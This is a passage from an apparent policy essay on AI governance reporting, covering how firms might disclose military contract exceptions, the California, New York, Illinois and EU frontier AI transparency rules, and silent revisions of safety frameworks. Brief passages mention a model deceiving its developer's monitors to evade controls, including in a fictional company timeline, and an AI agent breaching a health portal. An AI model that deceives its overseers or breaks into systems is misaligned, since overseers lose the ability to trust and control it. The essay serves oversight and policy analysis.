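A company should also check what the customer has already made public. By 2026, the names of the four military contractors and the $200 million ceilings were public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) added up more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for work with nine AI firms in one fiscal year. When the government withholds text to protect a company's commercial interests, the company can often waive that protection, so it shouldn't blame the government for all of the secrecy.

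Anthropic already publishes part of what belongs in the right-hand column. Its *Usage Policy* states that it may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic considers: whether the models suit the task, the agency's legal powers and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. For example, Anthropic might allow a carefully selected agency to use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations would remain.

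That account explains the rule reasonably well, but not how the company has used it. Anthropic doesn't say how many exceptions it has made or which role approves them. According to the page, Anthropic for now limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A yearly report could confirm, without naming any agency, that every exception in force respects that limit.

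Anthropic also loosens safeguards for approved users through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes make the software less likely to block work that the published rules may already allow, whereas a government exception can change what the customer is permitted to do. A combined count of the two would mean little, because thousands of approved biologists could obscure one military contract.

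Some facts are missing from company reports because the company doesn't have them. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. In a letter about classified work described by the Miami Herald, Google employees raised a similar concern that harmful use could occur without their knowledge. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, notes that the Pentagon, as a customer, may also lack the data to monitor how well military AI systems perform, because many of them are proprietary. For each type of exception, a company should therefore state whether it can monitor the customer's use or has to rely on the customer's word.

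### Counting exceptions

The simplest way for a company to show how far it departs from its own rules is to publish the number of exceptions of each type. But if the counts are exact, readers may be able to infer a confidential contract by comparing them with last year's and combining any change with other news.

In this invented example, a company publishes exact counts for two years. In May 2027 it announces a contract with a navy, its only new government customer that year. None of its government contracts end.

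| What the exception allows | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | In bands of five, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | 6 | 6 | 5–9 |
| Cyber operations | 2 | 2 | 0–4 |
| Help with selecting targets | 0 | 1 | 0–4 |
| All government contracts | 12 | 13 | 10–14 |

A reader can infer a confidential term by subtracting last year's figures from this year's. The number of government contracts rose by one, and the navy is the new customer. The number of exceptions for help with selecting targets also rose by one, and no other type of exception became more common. Unless an existing customer renegotiated its contract during the year, the navy's contract allows help with selecting targets. The company has revealed this term even though neither the announcement nor the report contained it.

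Bands prevent this inference. Every figure stays in the same band, so the reader can't tell whether the navy has an exception. But the reader also can't tell that the company has begun to permit target selection, which is probably the most important change of the year, because the figure appears as 0–4 in both editions. Six more contracts for translating foreign broadcasts would matter much less, but they would certainly move a figure into a higher band.

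The company could report zero separately and start the first band at one. Readers would then see the row for target selection change from "none" to "1–4", but they could also identify the navy again. No choice of band avoids this, because when a type of exception has one holder and the company has one known new customer, revealing that the type now exists points to that customer.

Bands can also reveal confidential information when a count moves from one band to the next. If exceptions for target selection had risen from four to five, the entry would have changed from 0–4 to 5–9. A reader who knew that the navy was the only new customer could then draw the same conclusion as from exact figures. Before publishing, a company should test each table against its own press releases and government contract announcements.

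Merging categories would partly solve this problem. If the company counted cyber operations and target selection together, the total would rise from two to three. Readers would learn that the navy probably has one of these two sensitive permissions, but not which one. They would also know that the company had made another serious exception, which the bands conceal.

American law on surveillance requests provides a precedent for reporting numbers in bands. Companies that receive certain national security orders, or national security letters (demands for customer records), often have to keep them secret. A section of the U.S. Code, *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*, lets them publish approximate totals in one of four formats. They can report twice a year in bands of 1,000 or 500, twice a year with a combined total in bands of 250, or once a year with a combined total in bands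 of 100. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, companies that use bands of 1,000 give separate figures for several categories, including the letters they received and the customer accounts or identifiers those letters targeted.

A company that wants to report a more precise number must give less detail about the kind of request, and for the narrowest bands it must also report less often. AI companies could adopt that trade-off, but they would need narrower bands. All four formats start at zero, and the narrowest first band is 0–99. A company with 13 government contracts could grant an exception in every one and still report the same band as if it had granted none. Bands of that size suit companies with hundreds or thousands of requests, but they would make a report on military AI contracts almost useless.

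### Standard terms and the customer's consent

Publishing a standard contract reduces the need for secrecy. If everyone can read the terms that apply to every government customer, naming an agency as a customer reveals nothing new about the terms of its contract. The company then has to report only departures from the standard.

OpenAI took a step in this direction when it asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Later agreements for classified networks covered eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the department announced that the tools were for "lawful operational use". But without a published standard text, The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* could only presume that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's terms. According to the Miami Herald, some of the companies did not yet have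 a formal contract.

The main weakness of standard terms is that changing a few words can remove most of their effect. In its negotiations with Anthropic, the department offered to ensure human oversight of the system and to retain the ability to override or disable it, but only "as appropriate". thezvi reports that Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the department avoid oversight by deciding it wasn't appropriate. A company could truthfully report that a contract contained its usual oversight clause whether or not the clause included those words. It should therefore publish its standard clauses in full and count any contract that weakens them as an exception. The count must include amendments, since the military contracts of 2025 had changed considerably by the following spring.

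A company can ask the customer in advance for consent to disclose departures from the standard. A clause might read, "The customer agrees that the company may publish the type of each exception, the date it took effect and the role that approved it." It is better to agree on this before signing than to ask later, when one side may already find the exception embarrassing. OpenAI published parts of its contract for a classified deployment the day after reaching the deal, so not every clause in such a contract has to be secret.

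However, a company needs bargaining power to get customers to accept consent clauses. The department was willing to cut off Anthropic over two usage restrictions, and it might react the same way to a demand for disclosure. Customers with ordinary terms will probably agree most readily, so the report would describe harmless exceptions in detail and leave out the rest. A company can reveal this bias by stating how many exceptions it omitted because a customer refused consent.

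For the most dangerous types, the company could refuse to grant an exception unless the customer agrees to let it publish the exception's type. This is the only real solution to the navy example, because the customer would know before signing that readers might identify it. The drawback is that some customers will go to a competitor with no such rule.

### Delay and redaction

A company can delay publishing a fact instead of hiding it permanently, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for some facts about internal models. For a customer contract, the delay might last until an operation or the contract ends. Late release protects the customer's current plans and still gives people a record for checking the company's earlier statements.

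But readers can't influence a contract that has expired. OpenAI's prototype contract runs for two years from the summer of 2025. If OpenAI had delayed publication of the February 2026 wording by two years, the public would have seen it in February 2028, after the original term had ended. Instead, OpenAI published the wording within a day and added clauses about surveillance two days later, following criticism. One episode can't prove that early publication generally improves contracts, but a long delay would have ruled out this correction. The company should also set a fixed release date when it signs, because a customer that renews every year could otherwise postpone publication indefinitely.

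Redaction allows a company to publish most of a document immediately. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI known as SB 53, contains a useful model. It applies to the documents that developers must publish under the law, and it permits redactions that are necessary for any of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
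- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law.

In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. A company could voluntarily follow the same rule in its governance report. In a section like "System Oversight", it might print: "We have withheld two pages on how our staff monitor this customer's use, at the customer's request and for national security reasons. We will keep the full text until 2032." Readers would learn more from this than from an unexplained redaction, and a later investigator would know that the original existed.

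The list of grounds for redaction doesn't include a customer's wish for privacy. To redact a private customer's contract terms, a company would need to show, for example, that the terms were its own trade secrets or that another law required it to withhold them. Martinez (2025) sees a related problem for developers that license proprietary information from others under non-disclosure agreements. The right to redact covers only published documents, so it does not resolve every conflict between those agreements and the law's other disclosure duties.

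Developers must explain their redactions, but they can shorten an explanation that would itself harm national security, perhaps to the words "national security". The redaction rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the secrecy was necessary.

A developer may not need to redact a contract exception, because SB 53 may not require it to publish one. The report that accompanies a new model must include "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, and a term that applies to one customer is not generally applicable. The company can therefore publish the general rule and omit the exception, with no sign in the report that anything is missing.

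SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition otherwise covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The exclusion was one of several amendments that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments under the law are about catastrophic risk, so they can leave out risks from lawful military use.

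The exclusion exempts military contracts only in part. The definition still covers unlawful federal activity and the activities of state agencies, foreign governments and private customers. It is less clear how the law would treat a model that evaded human control while a federal agency was using it lawfully. Still, a reader who relies on the Californian documents alone could learn a great deal about a model's public safeguards without learning anything about the version the military uses. A voluntary report can fill that gap by stating whether its figures include federal contracts.

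### Warrant canaries and attestations

A company that can't disclose an event may be able to signal it by no longer stating that it hasn't happened. This method is called a warrant canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. For example, an internet company regularly publishes a statement such as "We have received no secret orders for user data". If it receives one, it omits the statement from its next report, and attentive readers can infer that an order arrived.

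The bands in the American surveillance law can work in a similar way. They apply to companies under a secrecy requirement, so on the law's wording a company that has never received an order can still report that it has received none. If its next report contains "0–99" instead, readers can guess that it has since received one.

An AI company could make the same kind of statement about its contracts: "On 31 December 2026, no contract allowed the use of our models to select targets without human approval." As long as the statement is true, it is more informative than any band and exposes no customer. OpenAI's three red lines, which its spokesperson repeated to The Intercept in September, are close to this. The company could publish them every year in the same words, along with the contract clauses that enforce them, so that readers could more easily spot an omission. Readers had to notice on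 their own when OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" use from its terms without announcing it.

But a missing sentence could mean that the company has signed such a contract, or only that its lawyers edited the report. Fixed wording and a promise to explain innocent deletions would make an unexplained deletion stronger evidence of a contract. A canary still works only once, because after the sentence is gone, readers can't tell whether the company has one such contract or twenty. The customer could also argue that deliberately dropping the sentence breaches confidentiality as much as an announcement would. A company that expects this dispute should settle it in the contract, or it may be pressured to keep printing a sentence that is no longer true.

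In an attestation, an independent auditor reads the contracts in confidence and publishes an opinion on the company's claims about them, so the company doesn't have to rely on readers' guesses. For the invented company, the auditor might write: "We read all 13 government contracts in force on 31 December 2027, with their amendments. The counts of exceptions are correct, and we found no exception of any other type."

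An auditor with access to the signed contract could have resolved the argument over "minimal refusal rates" by confirming whether the phrase was in it, without disclosing any other term. An audit would also make wide bands more acceptable, because someone outside the company would have seen the exact figures. The public would still not know about the first contract for target selection unless the auditor was free to mention it.

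The auditor would need security clearance to read classified terms, and the government, which is the customer, decides who gets it. A company should therefore disclose how many contracts the auditor could not read. Reading the contracts also would not show how the software behaves. OpenAI may be right that it never agreed in writing to minimal refusals, but a company can loosen a customer's filters without a clause requiring it. To detect that, the auditor would have to send the same test requests to the customer's version of the model and to the public one, and compare how often each refuses.

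## What AI transparency laws require companies to publish

Three American states and the European Union require the largest AI developers to disclose part of what a governance report would contain, but none requires the report itself. Developers must instead produce separate documents on safety frameworks, new models, internal use and incidents, and several of these go to an authority rather than the public.

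California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of her state's law on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. The three laws share most of their wording.

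### Who the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must provide basic model reports and incident reports. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also provide a public framework and regular summaries of internal risk. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters.

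According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in July 2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold, so they cover more models.

A threshold based on computation can miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently. California's Department of Technology must therefore advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

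### The framework and its revisions

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of internal use. Another topic, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest, overlaps with a governance report, but the framework only has to address catastrophic risk.

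The law sets no standard for how good these practices must be; a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That wording may give New York's regulator better grounds to object to a vague framework, but the regulator can't use it until January.

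A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". All three states give the developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and a justification. The company can therefore work under a new policy for a month before anyone outside sees it. If the yearly review leads to no changes, the company doesn't have to publish anything.

### Reports on each model

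A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card.

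Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it much easier to compare different models' reports.

A company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to outsiders. A model that only its own staff use needs no report, however heavily they use it. If the company changes a model after release, it must publish a new report only if the result counts as a "substantially modified" model, and the company describes in its own framework how it decides that.

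### What only the authorities see

Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal models. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but the legislature moved them to a confidential channel to address opponents' concerns. All three states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws.

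A developer in California can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance specifies quarterly deadlines.

Incident reports are confidential too. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

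These laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. An AI agent could break into a government database without meeting any of these conditions, so the breach of the Australian health portal might not have required a report.

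California, New York and Illinois will publish annual reports with anonymised totals of incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which company had them. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The statement is mostly a registration form with the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A company renews it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner after a material change. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

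### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act leaves the details to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

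Signatories write a framework much like California's, but they must send the full text and any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Signatories also send the AI Office a model report by the time a model goes on sale in Europe, although they can sometimes deliver the complete version slightly later.

A signatory must then update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that hasn't changed or that the company is about to replace. This is closer to periodic reporting than any public disclosure the states require, because an update can be due without a new release. But each report covers one model and goes to the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic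 risk.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025 for the underlying duties |
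| Framework | Public | Public | Public | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 12 months |
| Material change | Public within 30 days, with a justification | Same | Same | To the AI Office within five business days |
| Model report | Public at release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | To the AI Office at release, then usually every six months |
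| Internal-use risk | Confidential, every three months | Same | Same | No separate quarterly summary |
| Incident | Confidential, 15 days | Confidential, 72 hours | Confidential, 72 hours | To the AI Office in 2 to 15 days |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission when a model meets the threshold |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly; redacted report public | Outside evaluation of some models |

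Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties as beginning in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028. The Illinois Act itself sets the later date only for the framework and audit. It gives no later date for model reports, quarterly summaries or incident reports, so a cautious company would begin all three in January 2027. This involves little extra work for a company that already files in California and New York.

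### One company's year

Hollin is a fictional American developer with $2 billion in revenue. It sells its models in all three states and in Europe, and it has signed the EU Code. The table covers Hollin through 2027, assuming its quarterly summaries are due at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the public receives | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The New York and Illinois laws take effect | The framework that Hollin already publishes for California, revised if New York needs more detail | Disclosure statements, filed by this date |
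| 10 March | Hollin releases a new model | A transparency report, inside the system card | A model report, to the AI Office |
| End of each quarter | A summary falls due | Nothing | A summary of internal-use risk assessments, to each state |
| 2 June | Hollin removes a biological-weapons filter from its internal coding assistant | Nothing, unless this changes the framework | Possibly a mention in the June summaries |
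| 1 July | Hollin raises a capability threshold in its framework | The new framework and a justification, by 31 July | The new framework, to the AI Office by 8 July |
| 10 September | Six months have passed since the release | Nothing | An updated model report, to the AI Office |
| 14 September, 10:00 | Staff have good reason to believe that a model deceived the company's monitors and materially increased catastrophic risk | Nothing | A report to New York and Illinois by 10:00 on 17 September, and to California by 29 September |
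| 4 October | Hollin grants a government customer a contract exception | Nothing | Nothing |

Hollin files constantly, but it has to publish only two new documents in the year under the American laws, the transparency report in March and the revised framework in July. Neither covers the filter, the deception or the contract exception. If Hollin's framework promises that specific filter on internal tools, removing it in June means either breaking the framework or publicly rewriting it. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", Hollin can remove the filter without publishing anything, so a company that writes a vague framework has less to disclose later.

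Hollin could cover all three events in a January 2028 governance report. It could list the filter's removal and the number of exceptions at once, and describe the September incident as far as security allowed. Illinois's framework and audit duties would begin the same month. Hollin would have to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

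### What remains voluntary

The next table compares the contents of a governance report with the closest legal duty. The last column shows what a company would still be disclosing voluntarily.

| Item in a governance report | Nearest legal duty | Who sees it | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can weaken or remove a control | Framework section on internal governance | Public | The role responsible for each control, and how often leaders overrule safety staff |
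| Inventory of controls | Framework section on safeguards against catastrophic risk | Public | A complete company-wide list, including controls against other harms |
| Test results | Summary of risk assessments for each new model | Public | Later retests, and results for each control |
| Incidents and repairs | Critical safety incident report | Authorities; anonymised totals for the public | Lesser incidents, and whether the company finished its repairs |
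| Contract exceptions | None; model reports cover only general restrictions | Nobody | Everything |
| Staff concerns | Internal anonymous channel; in California, yearly totals from the Attorney General | Mostly the company | The number of concerns and what came of them |
| Changes since last year | Modified framework with a justification | Public | Changes to controls that leave the framework's text alone |
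| Internal models | Quarterly summary | Authorities | Any public account |
| Independent checking | Illinois audit from 2028 | Public, with redactions | Assurance on the governance report itself |

A company can save work by reusing the required documents. The framework and model reports can fill several rows if the governance report links to the exact version in force and adds what they leave out. Staff have already collected the information for the quarterly summaries, so they could also write a public version of each one with the sensitive details removed. Anything the company adds voluntarily about catastrophic risk must still be accurate, because the state laws ban materially false or misleading statements on that subject.

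Which items are required and which are voluntary could change. New York's office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and the Act expressly allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. The office could try to make companies publish whether they had completed their repairs. Requiring them to publish contract exceptions looks harder, because the Act has no specific provision on those exceptions and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

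### Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations

One American duty to report on a company as a whole comes from corporate law, and it long predates the AI statutes. Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law applies to public benefit corporations, including Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business. At least once every two years, such a corporation must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement has four parts:

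- the objectives that the board set
- the standards that the board adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives
- an assessment of its success.

This resembles a governance report because it recurs on a schedule, covers the whole company and requires facts measured against standards chosen beforehand. If a board adopted "no safety control removed without the approval of the Chief Risk Officer" as one of its standards, the company would have to tell stockholders whether it had met that standard.

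The rule is weak in other respects. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so the statement may never mention safety controls. The statement goes to stockholders, and Delaware requires neither publication nor an outside check. A corporation's certificate of incorporation or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of a third party's standard or certification. Anthropic's promise to publish a report every year already exceeds the minimum on frequency and audience. But a promise in a foreword is easier to drop than a bylaw, so a company that wanted its report to last could write the yearly date and the duty to publish into its bylaws.

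### How implementation has gone

Little public information exists about SB 53's first year, partly because much of what companies file is confidential. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, so developers had to use the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

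*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, treats several basic choices about California's SB 53 as unsettled: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The study also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps for a law that had been in force for ten months. The study still calls SB 53 a critical first step, and its summary notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

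The study's writers know the subject closely, but their involvement in it is also a drawback. After finishing their work on the study, one joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another joined the office that receives the reports. This is a reason to look for other evidence on how well the system works, though the study does criticize California.

John Bailey compared the three state laws in October for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A group that includes the law's sympathisers agrees. Neither has much evidence about results, because regulators have barely started to publish any.

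New York has prepared more than California did before its law takes effect. It has opened a registration portal and created an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help that office review companies' frameworks. California has most obviously lacked staff who can read a framework critically. New York's Attorney General also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

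Companies have adjusted their documents. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three state laws on the day in May 2026 that the Illinois House passed SB 315. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would make the three state laws work almost like a national one. The adjusted documents are good evidence that the laws influence what companies write, but they don't show whether the laws also influence which filters companies keep switched on.

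### Evidence for later rules, or a substitute for them

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write good safety standards. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be harmed. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks what they report and learns what to require next. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter bill.

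Critics reply that California's SB 53 provides little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check whether they comply. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them to reduce opposition.

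A second objection is that even if officials could check everything and found a safeguard too weak, SB 53 itself would give them no standard to enforce against it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. A company could comply with the law by publishing a framework with a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities and following it. If the threshold became inconvenient, the company could raise it and publish its reasons within 30 days.

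California's plans partly answer the fear that disclosure will crowd out standards, since the state was considering substantive rules less than eleven months after its disclosure law took effect. In September 2026 Newsom ordered experts to propose stronger rules within two months. The options included having independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The recommendations of 18 November went further, calling for the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through to deployment, widen incident reporting and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which drew on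 the governor's announcement.

The company filings shouldn't get credit for that change, because the governor's order responded to alarming incidents that were already public, above all an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The order also proposed updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include such losses of control, which suggests that officials doubted the existing definition would capture the evidence they most needed. The case for disclosure first is therefore reasonable but unproven. It becomes much stronger if regulators receive reports of the right incidents and have people to check them, and California is still working on both. The November recommendations also remain proposals, so for now companies there set their own standards.

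### Federal proposals and state law

No federal law requires AI developers to publish any of these documents. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal approach in late November 2026 relied mainly on voluntary safeguards, and several bipartisan bills had not passed Congress.

The proposal that most clearly threatens state law is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would create a national version of the states' approach and block certain state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would leave much of the existing patchwork intact, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), but laws on how companies develop frontier models are the most exposed to such a block. A company that schedules its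 reports around California's 30-day rule would need to check whether the federal text kept that rule.

The bipartisan proposals that Tam describes also go beyond disclosure. They include independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down potentially dangerous systems. If Congress passed such requirements without overriding state law, companies would probably have to make federal filings as well as state ones.

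Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws all let developers meet certain state duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and model reports. In Illinois, it covers the whole Act, but the federal standard must also require independent audits comparable to the state's own. Until a state designates a qualifying federal standard, companies must follow each state's rules separately.

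## Recording changes to safety controls so that readers can see them

A company can comply with all of these laws and still leave readers unable to tell which promises it has dropped. A policy's rules are those in force on its date, so they don't show which commitments the company has deleted. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but in version 3.0, from February 2026, it introduced the policy as a voluntary framework. The later version's changelog still mentions the earlier commitment, in an entry from October 2024, but readers of a policy without a changelog would have no such record.

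A company's summary of a revision can also omit a change to its safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of safeguards, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the promise without noting this in the main version history on its website. Obsolete then updated the article because the same page linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change.

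Anthropic disclosed in the changelog at the end of the policy that it had dropped its commitment to define each level's evaluations in advance. It would instead reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its website summary of the same revision, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

### How to measure a silent revision

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They warned that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat. Zhu (2026) measured this problem in *Silent Revision*, which defines a silent revision as a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify, regardless of motive.

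Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version, 43 files in all, along with nine related documents and each company's account of each revision. These accounts were changelogs, announcements or redlines (copies that mark every altered word). Seven of the companies had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions.

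Other groups already track such edits. According to Zhu, the closest earlier effort is the AI Policy Watchtower, in which The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive has checked generative AI services' policy texts twice a day since November 2025 and now follows 56 texts from 12 services. Readers can use these logs to prove that a text changed. Zhu also compared each change with the company's explanation, which makes it possible to calculate how much a company left out.

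Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu then looked for each commitment in the next version of the document and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu recorded new commitments as a separate group. If a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

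A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what must follow from a given result.

Replacing "will" with "may" in a commitment is a material change, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the list then sets the commitment's scope, but not if it begins with "for example".

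For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone.

| Code | What a reader could learn from the account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | In 2026 Meta recorded that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Which commitment or class of commitments changed, but not how | In 2026 Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence"; discussions on improving its framework had gone from every six months to at least every twelve |
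| Silent | Nothing that would help locate the change | In 2025 OpenAI weakened a promise to keep enabling external research and government access; none of its twelve changelog items mentioned this |

There are two versions of the silent revision rate, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a partial announcement is enough:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

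Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### The rates for Anthropic's largest revision

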